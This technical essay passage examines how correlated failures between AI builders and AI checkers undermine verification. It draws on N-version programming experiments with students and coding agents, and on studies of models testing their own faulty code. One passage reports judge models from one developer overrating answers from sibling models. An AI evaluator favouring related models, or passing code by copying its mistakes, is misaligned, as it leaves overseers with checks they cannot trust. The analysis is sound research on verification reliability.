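The new term is the covariance between the builder's failure and the checker's miss on a single input, averaged over all inputs. The equation follows from the definition of covariance, so it holds however the builder and checker are related. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) derives an equation of the same form for two programs whose developments share some influence, such as a clarification of the specification.

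Cov(θ, ν) corresponds to shared difficulty, and E[Cov(failure, miss | x)] corresponds to carried-over context. Salako and Strigini treat the "mental blind spots" of people with similar schooling and reference books as shared difficulty, because these blind spots make certain inputs hard for both teams even if a manager keeps the teams strictly separate. Blind spots common to two sessions of one AI model are shared difficulty for the same reason.

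Which of the two terms a shared omission falls under depends on whether the assessor treats the agent's breakdown of the requirement as fixed or as a matter of chance. For example, the builder and checker may both miss kneeling people because they work from the same breakdown, which has no entry for them. This omission counts as carried-over context if the breakdown is treated as a matter of chance, and as shared difficulty if it is treated as fixed, because kneeling people are then hard for both sides. To decide whether a fresh session would help, an assessor should treat the breakdown as a matter of chance, because a fresh session would write its own.

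Shared tests can create the same kind of dependence between two components, even if their builders never communicate. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analysed two programs whose developers debug them with the same set of tests. With two pedestrian detectors, for example, the developers fix both if the tests include kneeling people and neither if they don't. On average, this makes the pair less reliable than if each program were tested with its own set of the same size. But if tests take a lot of work to create and little to run, it can be better to run both sets on both programs, because this removes more faults from each.

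The carried-over term can also be negative. A checker who reads the builder's code may notice an awkward passage and test it harder, which makes a miss less likely where the builder has failed. Salako and Strigini give a related example in which a manager lets two teams choose their own algorithms but insists that the choices differ. They also prove that, if a shared influence tends to push both sides the same way on every input, replacing it with two independent draws from the same source never makes the average result worse, provided everything else stays the same. Cancelling a round of shared testing doesn't meet that condition, because it removes a shared influence but also leaves more faults in both programs.

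Doctors who read X-ray films for breast cancer face a similar problem when a computer marks suspicious features for them. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), the first model assumes that the reader examines the film before looking at the marks, and it needs only one covariance for missed features. But the marks may influence what readers notice, and nobody can be sure that readers follow the intended order. Strigini and colleagues therefore turned to a model with two separate rates for the reader's errors, one for films on which the computer succeeds and one for films on which it fails. For a builder and checker, the equivalent is

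P(undetected failure) = P(builder fails) × P(checker misses | builder fails)

This avoids having to separate the two covariances. The second factor is the checker's miss rate on failures this builder actually produces, which could be quite different from a miss rate measured on planted faults, as in Sion and April's experiment.

### How much the covariances can matter

Suppose the builder fails half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, and the checker misses failures half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Each has an average error rate of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Multiplying the averages gives 0.000025, or 25 undetected failures per million inputs. The true figure depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both and whether the checker has seen the builder's work.

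| Relationship | Product of averages | Shared difficulty | Carried-over context | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs do not overlap | 0.000025 | −0.000025 | 0 | 0 |
| Same hard inputs, separate work | 0.000025 | 0.002475 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Same hard inputs, and the checker misses exactly when the builder fails | 0.000025 | 0.002475 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

If the two sides find the same inputs hard but work separately, both go wrong on a quarter of those inputs. The undetected failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is 100 times the product of the averages. The checker catches only half of the builder's failures, even though its average miss rate is just 0.5%. If it misses exactly when the builder fails, it catches none of them, and the undetected rate equals the builder's failure rate of 0.005.

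The two average rates are the same in every row. Someone who knows only those averages can conclude that the undetected rate is between zero and 0.005, because it cannot exceed either average. A cautious assessor with no evidence about the covariances would have to assume 0.005, and so give the check no credit.

### What 30,000 passed tests can establish

Suppose a component that triggers emergency braking passes 30,000 generated tests without a failure. If its failure rate on inputs of that kind is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^30,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/30,000, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10,000.

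Safety engineers use this kind of calculation for real systems. Littlewood and colleagues give about 4,600 failure-free tests as the number needed for 99% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. The software protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor went through the larger number of tests. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this calculation holds only if the tests represent actual use.

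Suppose the generator omits 0.5% of the operating domain, measured by how often those inputs occur, and the component fails on half of the omitted inputs, perhaps because the same generator supplied its training data. The true failure rate is then at least 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is 25 times the bound. Three million passes would lower the bound to one in a million for inputs like those generated, but the omitted inputs would still add 0.0025 to the true rate. ν is 1 on the omitted inputs, however many tests the checker runs.

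Testing on real inputs could reveal the problem quickly. At a failure rate of 0.0025, a random sample of about 1,200 inputs from actual use has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Someone would still have to label those inputs correctly to recognise the failure.

Under-representing a class is less serious than omitting it. If the generator produced the missing class at a hundredth of its true frequency, 30,000 tests would contain about 1.5 examples on average, and the chance of seeing no failure would be 47%. Three million tests would contain about 150 examples and reveal about 75 failures.

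The same test set might be adequate for a different component. If another company trained its braking component on real traffic footage, and it failed on only 1 in 10,000 of the omitted inputs, the omission would add 0.0000005 to its failure rate. The generator would still have its blind spot, but the component would no longer share it. This supports Ghanem's argument that independence is a property of a particular pair.

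### Assumptions behind the formulas

The results with θ and ν are averages over everything a process might produce, so they don't describe the particular component a carmaker delivers. Two versions can fail on entirely different inputs even if the process that made them has a positive covariance, and an unlucky pair can be much worse than average. The theory can help a company choose between processes, but somebody still has to assess the finished component.

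Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently and that the mix of inputs stays the same. Video from a car breaks the first assumption, because a component that misses a kneeling person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. A test with 30,000 frames may therefore contain far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. One remedy is to count each episode as one input, as Littlewood and colleagues do for demands on a reactor's protection system. For the pedestrian detector, an episode could be one encounter with one person.

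Most of Popov and Littlewood's results require a perfect test oracle. Without a reliable oracle, developers sometimes run two versions on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. This can't reveal a failure in which both versions give the same wrong output. In the worst case, where all joint failures are identical, the method makes each version more reliable but leaves the number of joint failures unchanged.

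Theory cannot give the size of the covariances for real models. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ for a new project, because that would take many independently developed versions of the same program. Under certain conditions, Salako and Strigini's theorems can show which of two processes is better, but not by how much.

AI agents have removed part of this obstacle by making extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 AI-written programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They had a reference program that gave the right answers. Estimating Cov(θ, ν) for a pedestrian detector would be harder, because it would require correctly labelled images of scenes that the builder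 and checker both handle badly, including scenes that neither accounted for.

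## Experiments in which many programmers or AI agents write the same program

Ron and colleagues took their specification and statistical test from an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It was the first experiment designed to test whether versions fail independently in N-version programming, where separately written versions of a program run side by side and the majority decides the output.

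### Twenty-seven versions of a missile-defence program

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and works out which of 15 conditions hold, for example whether some set of three points is too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius. It then uses the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, in Pascal, from the same document and 15 worked examples. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs.

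Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared them with a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from the gold program's. The students' programs did well by this strict standard. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

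Independent programs would sometimes fail together by chance. To find out how often, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate to calculate P0, the probability that no version fails on an input, and P1, the probability that exactly one does. With n inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is

μ = n(1 − P0 − P1)

For the 1986 data this comes to 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a blog about software research. The z statistic expresses the gap between this number and the observed number, K, in standard deviations:

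z = (K − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ/n))

If the failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only about once in 100 experiments. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51 and rejected independence. A high z is strong evidence of some dependence, but it doesn't measure its strength, because running the same programs on four times as many inputs would roughly double z.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. In one case, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also describes programs that failed together because of apparently different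 mistakes. Certain unusual inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which difficulty is a property of the input, so two programs can have dependent failures without sharing a mistake.

### Objections to the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, with a small program and too few acceptance tests. A rigorous process, they said, would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six versions in which identical faults were rare.

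In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The six-version study had counted identical faults but, as far as they could find, had never tested whether failures coincided. A separate NASA study of 20 versions from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, did run that test and also rejected independence. Inexperience was not the obvious cause, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that coincided with those of a student who had no professional experience.

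This refutes the claim that bad programming produced the result. Knight and Leveson said that only a controlled experiment could show whether a stricter process would weaken the dependence. They doubted that more testing would help much. In a study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because people who create test data are likely to make the same errors as people who write the programs.

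ORA, a software-verification company, raised a more technical objection in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994). Rounding can turn a borderline "true" into "false", so if the gold program uses one sound method of calculation and several students use another, the students' programs will all differ from it on the same borderline inputs, although none of them is wrong. Four of the 1986 versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson counted this as a fault, but ORA saw no reason why comparing cosines should be less accurate. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't account for the result, because the disputed cosine fault made two or more versions fail together on only eight of the 1,255 inputs.

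### The same specification, 40 years later

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. An agent system lets a language model read files, run programs and correct its own work. The five systems ran 23 models in total, and each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, which gave 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification word for word and 15 examples, with no hint about which algorithms to use.

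Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. As The Shape of Code notes, the agents had no chance to fix rejected programs, so the 48 are only the first submissions that passed, not a sample of everything the agents wrote.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. There were 429 coincident failures, against 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.20). This understates the dependence, because one poor program inflates the expected number. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often overlap with others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, against 2.7 expected by chance.

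The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In 1986, by contrast, coincident failures were spread over many small groups of programs whose membership varied. The table compares the two experiments. Its last row, calculated from the same counts, gives the chance that a second program fails on an input where a randomly chosen first program has failed.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
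|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that a second program fails too | 2% | 15% |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but when one failed, another was about eight times as likely to fail with it. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the two experiments drew their random inputs differently. Knight and Leveson used a profile that engineers at Boeing considered realistic, while Ron and colleagues spread the radar points evenly over a square. When The Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reran a few of the agents' programs with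 more closely clustered points, failure rates rose by as much as 3.9 times.

### The wrong circle

The 419 shared failures come from conditions 9 and 14, both of which depend on whether three points fit in a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three.

The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. In a flatter triangle, their sizes can differ greatly. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 encloses them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

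The fault seldom affects the output. Condition 9 is true if at least one set of three points is too spread out. When the program wrongly judges one set to be too spread out, there is often another set that is, so the answer is still correct. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

ORA found the same mistake in code that students at Syracuse University had written for this specification. The specification says only that the points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, so a programmer has to work out that this means the smallest enclosing circle. Textbooks give a standard formula for the circle through three points, and overlapping training data would make models from every company likely to use it. Public solutions to this much-used specification may also have been in their training data. The experiment can't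 separate these causes, but the agents never saw each other's work, so none of the dependence comes from context carried over from one program to another.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for two conditions about angles, because the specification allows two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs had to use. The circle conditions are harder to blame on the specification, because its wording determines the right answer and 30 of the 48 programs avoided the shared failures. Naming the right circle explicitly might still have helped, but the specification's writer would have needed to know in advance that programmers go wrong there.

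### Same agent system, different agent system

If relatedness matters, two programs from the same agent system should fail together more often than two from different systems. Ron and colleagues measured this with a correlation, φ (phi), which equals 1 when two programs fail on exactly the same inputs. φ was 1 for 34 of the 52 same-system pairs (65%) and 87 of the 158 mixed pairs (55%). The difference was larger among pairs with no positive correlation, which made up only six of the same-system pairs (12%) but 50 of the mixed pairs (32%). Using different systems therefore seems to have reduced shared failures, though more than half of the mixed pairs still failed on exactly the same inputs.

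These percentages rest on less evidence than 210 pairs would suggest. One group of 16 programs accounts for 120 of the 121 identical pairs. If one program in that group had used the right circle, 15 of those pairs would not have been identical.

The comparison also leaves out every pair in which at least one program never failed, because φ is then undefined. This excludes 918 of the 1,128 pairs, including some of the best evidence for diversity. None of Codex's 11 accepted programs failed on any input, so they have no coincident failures with any other program. If all pairs are included, the share with identical failures falls to 15% for the same system and 10% for different systems.

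Codex's clean record may have been partly luck. The Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reran programs from the researchers' released data, a somewhat different set from the published 48. One Codex program and one Claude Code program each failed on 421 inputs. On five new sets of a million inputs each, their failure counts differed, but never by more than two, so the two programs probably contain slightly different versions of the same mistake.

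Agent systems also don't correspond to model families. OpenCode ran both Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma models, so some "same-system" pairs combined models from different developers. A program by Gemma in OpenCode and one by Gemini in its own system count as a mixed pair, although Google made both models. Both misclassifications would tend to make the same-system and mixed groups look more alike than they would if pairs were sorted by family. The data could be sorted again by developer, but there are so few distinct faults that the result would still depend heavily on which developers' models made the circle mistake.

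Changing the programming language made no obvious difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages for which φ is defined, 81 (again 55%) consisted of two programs that failed on identical inputs. This is unsurprising for a mistake in geometry, since the same wrong formula is as easy to write in Rust as in Pascal.

### What a majority vote removes

Extra versions can reduce failures even when the programs don't fail independently. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed on the same input. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups (68%) never failed. Ron and colleagues regard this as the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy.

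Voting helped some groups of three much more than others, which the average does not show. A vote protects against the poor program with 10,469 failures, because two better programs outvote it on most of those inputs. The worst group failed on only 419 inputs. Those are the inputs with the wrong circle, and any group with at least two of the 18 affected programs fails on all of them. There are 5,406 such groups, or 31% of the total. Almost none of the other groups ever failed.

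A company that builds one group of three therefore gets either 419 failures per million or, in almost all other cases, none, rather than 131. A single program chosen at random would have had a 37.5% chance of having the shared failures. Voting among three programs only reduces the chance that these failures reach the final output to 31%. If more than half of the programs had contained the fault, voting would have increased that chance.

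The students' programs gained much more from the same procedure. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the average failure rate in the 1986 experiment fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for three, a drop of about 94%, compared with 66% for the agents. The students' versions were individually worse, but their faults were more varied, so voting could correct more failures.

If all the versions used the wrong circle, comparing their answers would not reveal the error. *An Experiment in Software Reliability* (Dunham and Lauterbach, 1988) describes an earlier study that relied on such comparisons, using three versions of a program for the same radar problem and a fourth that had been extensively tested. Each launch condition is either true or false, so two programs that both get a condition wrong always give the same answer.

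### From launch conditions to a pedestrian detector

None of these programs is a trained component. Their faults are in explicit formulas that somebody can read and correct, while a detector's faults come largely from its data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether two image generators would both leave out kneeling people. They are more directly relevant to the ordinary code around a trained component, which selects scenes, calculates labels, determines which objects count and computes the score.

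Suppose the carmaker's agent writes one script that labels people beside the planned path and another that decides which missed people count against the detector. Both scripts need the distance from a person to the path. On a bend, a script might wrongly measure to the straight line between the path's start and end, so a person standing on the outside of the bend would seem too far away to matter. If both scripts do this, that person has no label in training, and missing them doesn't count against the detector in testing. The agents in the experiment made mistakes with this sort of geometry. One of their lesser faults was to measure distance to a line segment when the specification called for the whole line. Asking a different agent system to write the second script might avoid the problem, but the 87 identical pairs are a reason not to assume so.

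The two experiments don't show how often this would happen with other programs, because both used one specification, which was full of geometry and had at least one well-hidden trap. Code that counts files or averages scores may have no such trap, while other tasks may have several. ORA recommended that future studies of N-version programming use a non-numerical program, partly to avoid disputes over rounding. Ron and colleagues name the single specification as a limit of their own work.

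The experiment also included only one run of each configuration. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Pascal program a hundred times, it might use the wrong circle every time or only ten times, and a single run can't distinguish these cases. A carmaker needs to know which is true before it relies on a fresh session of the same model, because a fresh session helps only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. Repeating each configuration would take little compute for a program of this size.

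A shared fault is easy to test for once someone has identified it. A single test case with a flat triangle could have exposed the wrong circle in all 18 programs, all of which passed 200 random tests. But an agent that believes the circle through three points is correct has no reason to write that test case.

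## Experiments in which a model tests code it has written

In both launch-interceptor experiments, a separate reference program supplied the correct answers. A model that tests its own code usually has no such program, so it has to work out the correct answers itself. Konstantinou and colleagues measured how well models do this after writing faulty code.

The tasks came from three public collections: HumanEval+ (164 small Python problems), MBPP (974 beginners' problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 more realistic tasks that use outside software libraries). Each task has a description in words, a correct reference program and a set of reference tests. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten programs per task, with settings that encouraged variety. None of the five is among the strongest models of 2026.

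The researchers kept programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output. They discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests, because such faults are easy to find. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The selected faults are therefore ones that models make themselves, but they are harder to expose than average.

Each model then wrote tests under two conditions. In the first, the session contained the task description and the faulty program, presented as the model's own answer. In the second, a fresh session contained only the task description. The model could repair tests that wouldn't run, but couldn't change an expected answer after seeing the program fail.

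### Triggering a fault and detecting it

A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference program give different outputs. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference program. Detection therefore also depends on the test's expected answer, which programmers write as an assertion.

Suppose the agent writes a small program that decides whether a missed pedestrian counts against the detector. The requirement covers people within 60 metres, including someone at exactly 60 metres, but the agent writes the condition as "distance less than 60", which leaves that person out.

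| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Result on the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 40 metres, expects "counts" | Counts | Counts | Passes. The fault is not triggered |
| Person at 60 metres, expects "does not count" | Counts | Does not count | Passes. The fault is triggered but not detected |
| Person at 60 metres, expects "counts" | Counts | Does not count | Fails. The fault is detected |

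The second test has the right input, but its assertion repeats the program's mistake. *BACE* (2026), which describes a method for judging generated code with generated tests, uses the term "coincidental pass" for wrong code that passes a wrong test.

### What the models missed

Tests written in the same session as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description in a fresh session. All five models did better in the fresh session, by 7.9 percentage points (Llama 3.3) to 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini), and every difference was statistically significant. Konstantinou and colleagues give the average difference as 11.7 points, but their five figures average 12.7. Most of their other averages are plain means, so the 11.7 is probably a mistake, but it doesn't affect the conclusion.

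They also gave a fresh session both the description and the faulty code. The table shows how many points of fault detection each model lost compared with a fresh session given only the description.

| Model | Fresh session with the code in view | Same session as the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
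| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 12.7 |

The two columns are close, so the harm seems to come mainly from seeing the code, whichever session wrote it. A fresh session therefore helps little if it is given the code. When the researchers removed the description and left only the code, the average loss rose only slightly, to 15.1 points, so the models made little use of the description once they could see a program.

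### Why more tests and more reasoning did not help

Konstantinou and colleagues tried three ways of getting the models to reason more about code they could see. The models summarised the code before testing it, reasoned step by step about what it should do, or wrote tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in those tests. On average, the fault detection rate with each method was 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone.

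The number of tests doesn't explain the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the checking questions and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected 7.6 points more faults. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain it either, since for the same model it was 97.3% in the fresh session and 97.4% in the session that had written the code. In the example above, the test at 40 metres counts towards coverage because it runs the faulty line, but it cannot reveal the fault. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise cautions that coverage measured on buggy code may be a poor indicator of whether the tests will detect the bug.

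Extra tests have diminishing value even when every expected answer is right, because tests from one source resemble each other. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, approximate this with a standard formula. If ρ (rho) is the average correlation between tests, n tests are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. For example, if each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault and ρ is 0.05, then no number of tests is worth more than 20 independent ones, and the chance of detection levels off at about 88%. In experiments with competition problems, detection did level off below 100%.

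In the main study, tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. The other sets more often triggered a fault without detecting it, because their assertions missed it. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem lies in the expected answers, although they didn't check the assertions directly.

A later study from the same group, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), tested this with the same five models. The researchers collected 6,066 faults, each triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. Test sets chosen for high coverage triggered about a third of these faults but detected only 1–2%. The researchers then kept the inputs that triggered a fault and had a model write new expected answers from the description without seeing the code. Detection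 rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%.

This supports the suspicion, with some reservations. The researchers needed the reference program, which a developer wouldn't have, to find the inputs worth keeping. The gain also appeared only in test sets chosen by mutation testing, which plants small changes in a program and counts how many the tests detect. Sets chosen by coverage didn't improve, and the study doesn't fully explain why. Most of the triggered faults still went undetected, so hiding the code only partly solved the problem.

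### What a fresh session leaves in place

Konstantinou and colleagues kept the model the same and changed what it could see, so the difference between 14% and 25% is an estimate of the harm from carried-over context. No model tested code written by another model, so the study cannot show what using a different model family would add.

The results directly estimate one quantity in the probability formulas, the chance that the checker misses a failure this builder actually produces. For these faults, it was about 86% when the checker could see the code and 75% when it could not. An assessor who assumed that a fresh session makes the check independent would overlook the three quarters of faults that the checker still missed.

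Shared difficulty could explain many of those. A model that misread "within 60 metres" when writing the program may well misread it again in a new session. But the researchers chose faults that are hard to expose, and these models may write weak tests for anybody's code. Separating these explanations would require similarly skilled testers from other model families to work on the same faults.

### Testing code that somebody else wrote

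A checker can adopt a mistake from code it did not write. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models from six developers write tests for 318 pieces of code from open-source Java projects, each containing a mistake that people had made and later fixed. They showed the models either the buggy or the fixed version, and called a test "misguided" if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one.

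One of the bugs is in a function that compares two pieces of text. The function should treat "abc" as equal to the same three letters stored in a different kind of text object, but the buggy version treats them as different. A model given this version wrote a test that passes only if the function treats them as different.

When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided, compared with 0.46% when they saw the fixed code. The share of tests that would expose the bug was 2.98% with the buggy code and 8.51% with the fixed code. People wrote these bugs, so a shared origin of the code and tests cannot explain the effect. A carmaker that used a second model family for testing but showed it the first family's code could get much the same result.

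Zhao, Zhou and Cohen reduced the problem by having the model describe what the code was meant to do, then write tests from that description with the code removed. The average number of buggy pieces of code that at least one test exposed rose from 45 to 73, but only to 52 when the model could still see the code beside the description.

Hiding correct code from a tester removes information that would help it work out the right answers. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, had three models write tests for correct programs, either from the code or from a description. Failed assertions made up 64% of the 151 errors in the tests. GPT-4o made fewer errors when it worked from the description, but Amazon Q made more. These results are compatible with the studies of faulty code. In practice, a tester doesn't know in advance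 whether the program is correct, and in a safety component a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed fault.

### Whether generated tests miss typical AI errors

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of self-made test on 200 competition problems. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected answers, its programs' pass rate was up to 40 points higher than on the official tests. The difference was at most 5 points when the model supplied random inputs and the answers came from a correct solution. This again suggests that the model's expected answers are a source of the gap, but the inputs may also be partly responsible, since a model that must work out each answer itself may choose shorter, easier ones.

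Studies seem to disagree about which errors such tests miss. Ma and colleagues found that test sets built mainly from model output missed many more faults in people's programs than in models' programs. They attribute this to people's errors being more varied. Models' errors cluster in a few patterns, so a few well-placed tests catch many of them. Hamidi and colleagues, however, found that generated tests missed nearly all of the AI-made faults in their study.

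In the first study, the expected answers in many of the test sets came from a correct program, while in the second the models wrote their own. The studies also included different faults, because Hamidi and colleagues kept only those that were hard to trigger. Generated test inputs may therefore be reasonably good at triggering ordinary errors in AI-written code, provided that the expected answers come from a source more reliable than the model.

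Studies also disagree about whether planted faults are a good substitute for the mistakes models make. Hamidi and colleagues argue that the small changes used in mutation testing don't resemble those mistakes, so a test set can detect many of the changes and still miss the real faults. *QTestBench* (2026), a study of tests for quantum-computing programs, found that planted faults and models' own wrong solutions led to nearly the same assessment of each test-writing model. The results could differ because Hamidi and colleagues chose especially hard faults, or because the studies used different kinds of program. The disagreement matters here because Sion and April's comparison of Claude and GPT testers used only planted faults.

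### When one model writes and another tests

In an ideal experiment, every model would write code and test the code written by every model, including itself. The testing would use fresh sessions and faults that the models actually made. Each experiment below covers part of this design.

Models differ greatly in their skill at testing, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* scored 15 models separately on writing programs and writing tests. To succeed, a test had to accept a correct program and reject selected faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests. If Astra caught more of the faults in Fable's code than Fable did, the whole reason could be Astra's greater skill at testing rather than its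 independence from Fable.

The same study then paired these two models and had them swap roles. The tester could run the program but not read it. It wrote tests from the task description and sent the coder comments and the names of the failed tests. The best pairing had an 88.8% chance of solving a task in all three attempts, compared with at most 78.8% for any single agent. This is encouraging, but the study didn't test Fable or Astra alone, or pair any model with a copy of itself, so the improvement could come from using stronger models, separating the roles, hiding the code from the tester or using different model families.

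Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers that read a piece of work and list its errors without running tests. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. Replacing the Claude review with a second GPT-5.4 review made no statistically significant difference, so the advantage might come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from combining different models.

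The two reviewers' misses were also not independent. In the run that produced the 56.7% figure, the Claude review missed 63% of the errors and the GPT-5.4 review missed 57%. If those misses had been independent, about 36% of the errors would have been missed by both reviews, but 43% were.

Song used a program to match the reviewers' comments to a Korean-language list of errors. In the same run, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, while the others were mostly in Korean, so the program may have given Claude too little credit. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) warns that unequal test setups like this can create large false differences between models.

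Song's result is compatible with Sion and April's, where a fresh session of the builder's own model caught more faults than a model from another company. Sion and April asked which tester should replace the builder's own, while Song asked which second reviewer to add. A weaker tester can be a poor replacement and still find faults that the first one missed. On the ten programs, for example, Claude's reviews scored higher than GPT-5.4's on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided. Song's experiment also used planted errors, so it too does not show how well a second model family catches the first one's own misunderstandings.

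There is some evidence that models from one developer are too lenient with each other. In *UQ* (2025), models judged answers to difficult questions. OpenAI's o-series models overrated answers from other models in that series, and Gemini strongly favoured its own. However, Claude was too generous to every model, and a procedure with repeated checks by o3 removed most of the bias. Judging an answer is a different task from writing a test, but the o-series result is a reason to doubt that another model from the same developer is much more independent than a fresh session of the same model.

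### From expected answers to labels

For a trained component, a test is usually an image and the expected answer is its label. An image of somebody kneeling beside a car triggers the pedestrian detector's fault, but the test detects the fault only if the image is labelled as containing a person.

Carried-over context can affect labels too. Suppose the carmaker first runs the detector on the test images and then has the generating model correct its output. If the detector has drawn boxes around everyone except the kneeling person, the model may accept the omission, as it accepted "less than 60". The builder's labelling rules could have the same effect if they mention only upright people. Labelling the images in a fresh session, without the detector's output or the builder's notes, would remove both influences.

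However, the effect may be quite different in size for test labels. A model can read a faulty program and copy its mistake, but a labeller cannot find a detector's mistake by reading its millions of parameters. Test labels also often exist before the detector does. The 11-point difference between 14% and 25% is therefore not an estimate of the effect on labels.

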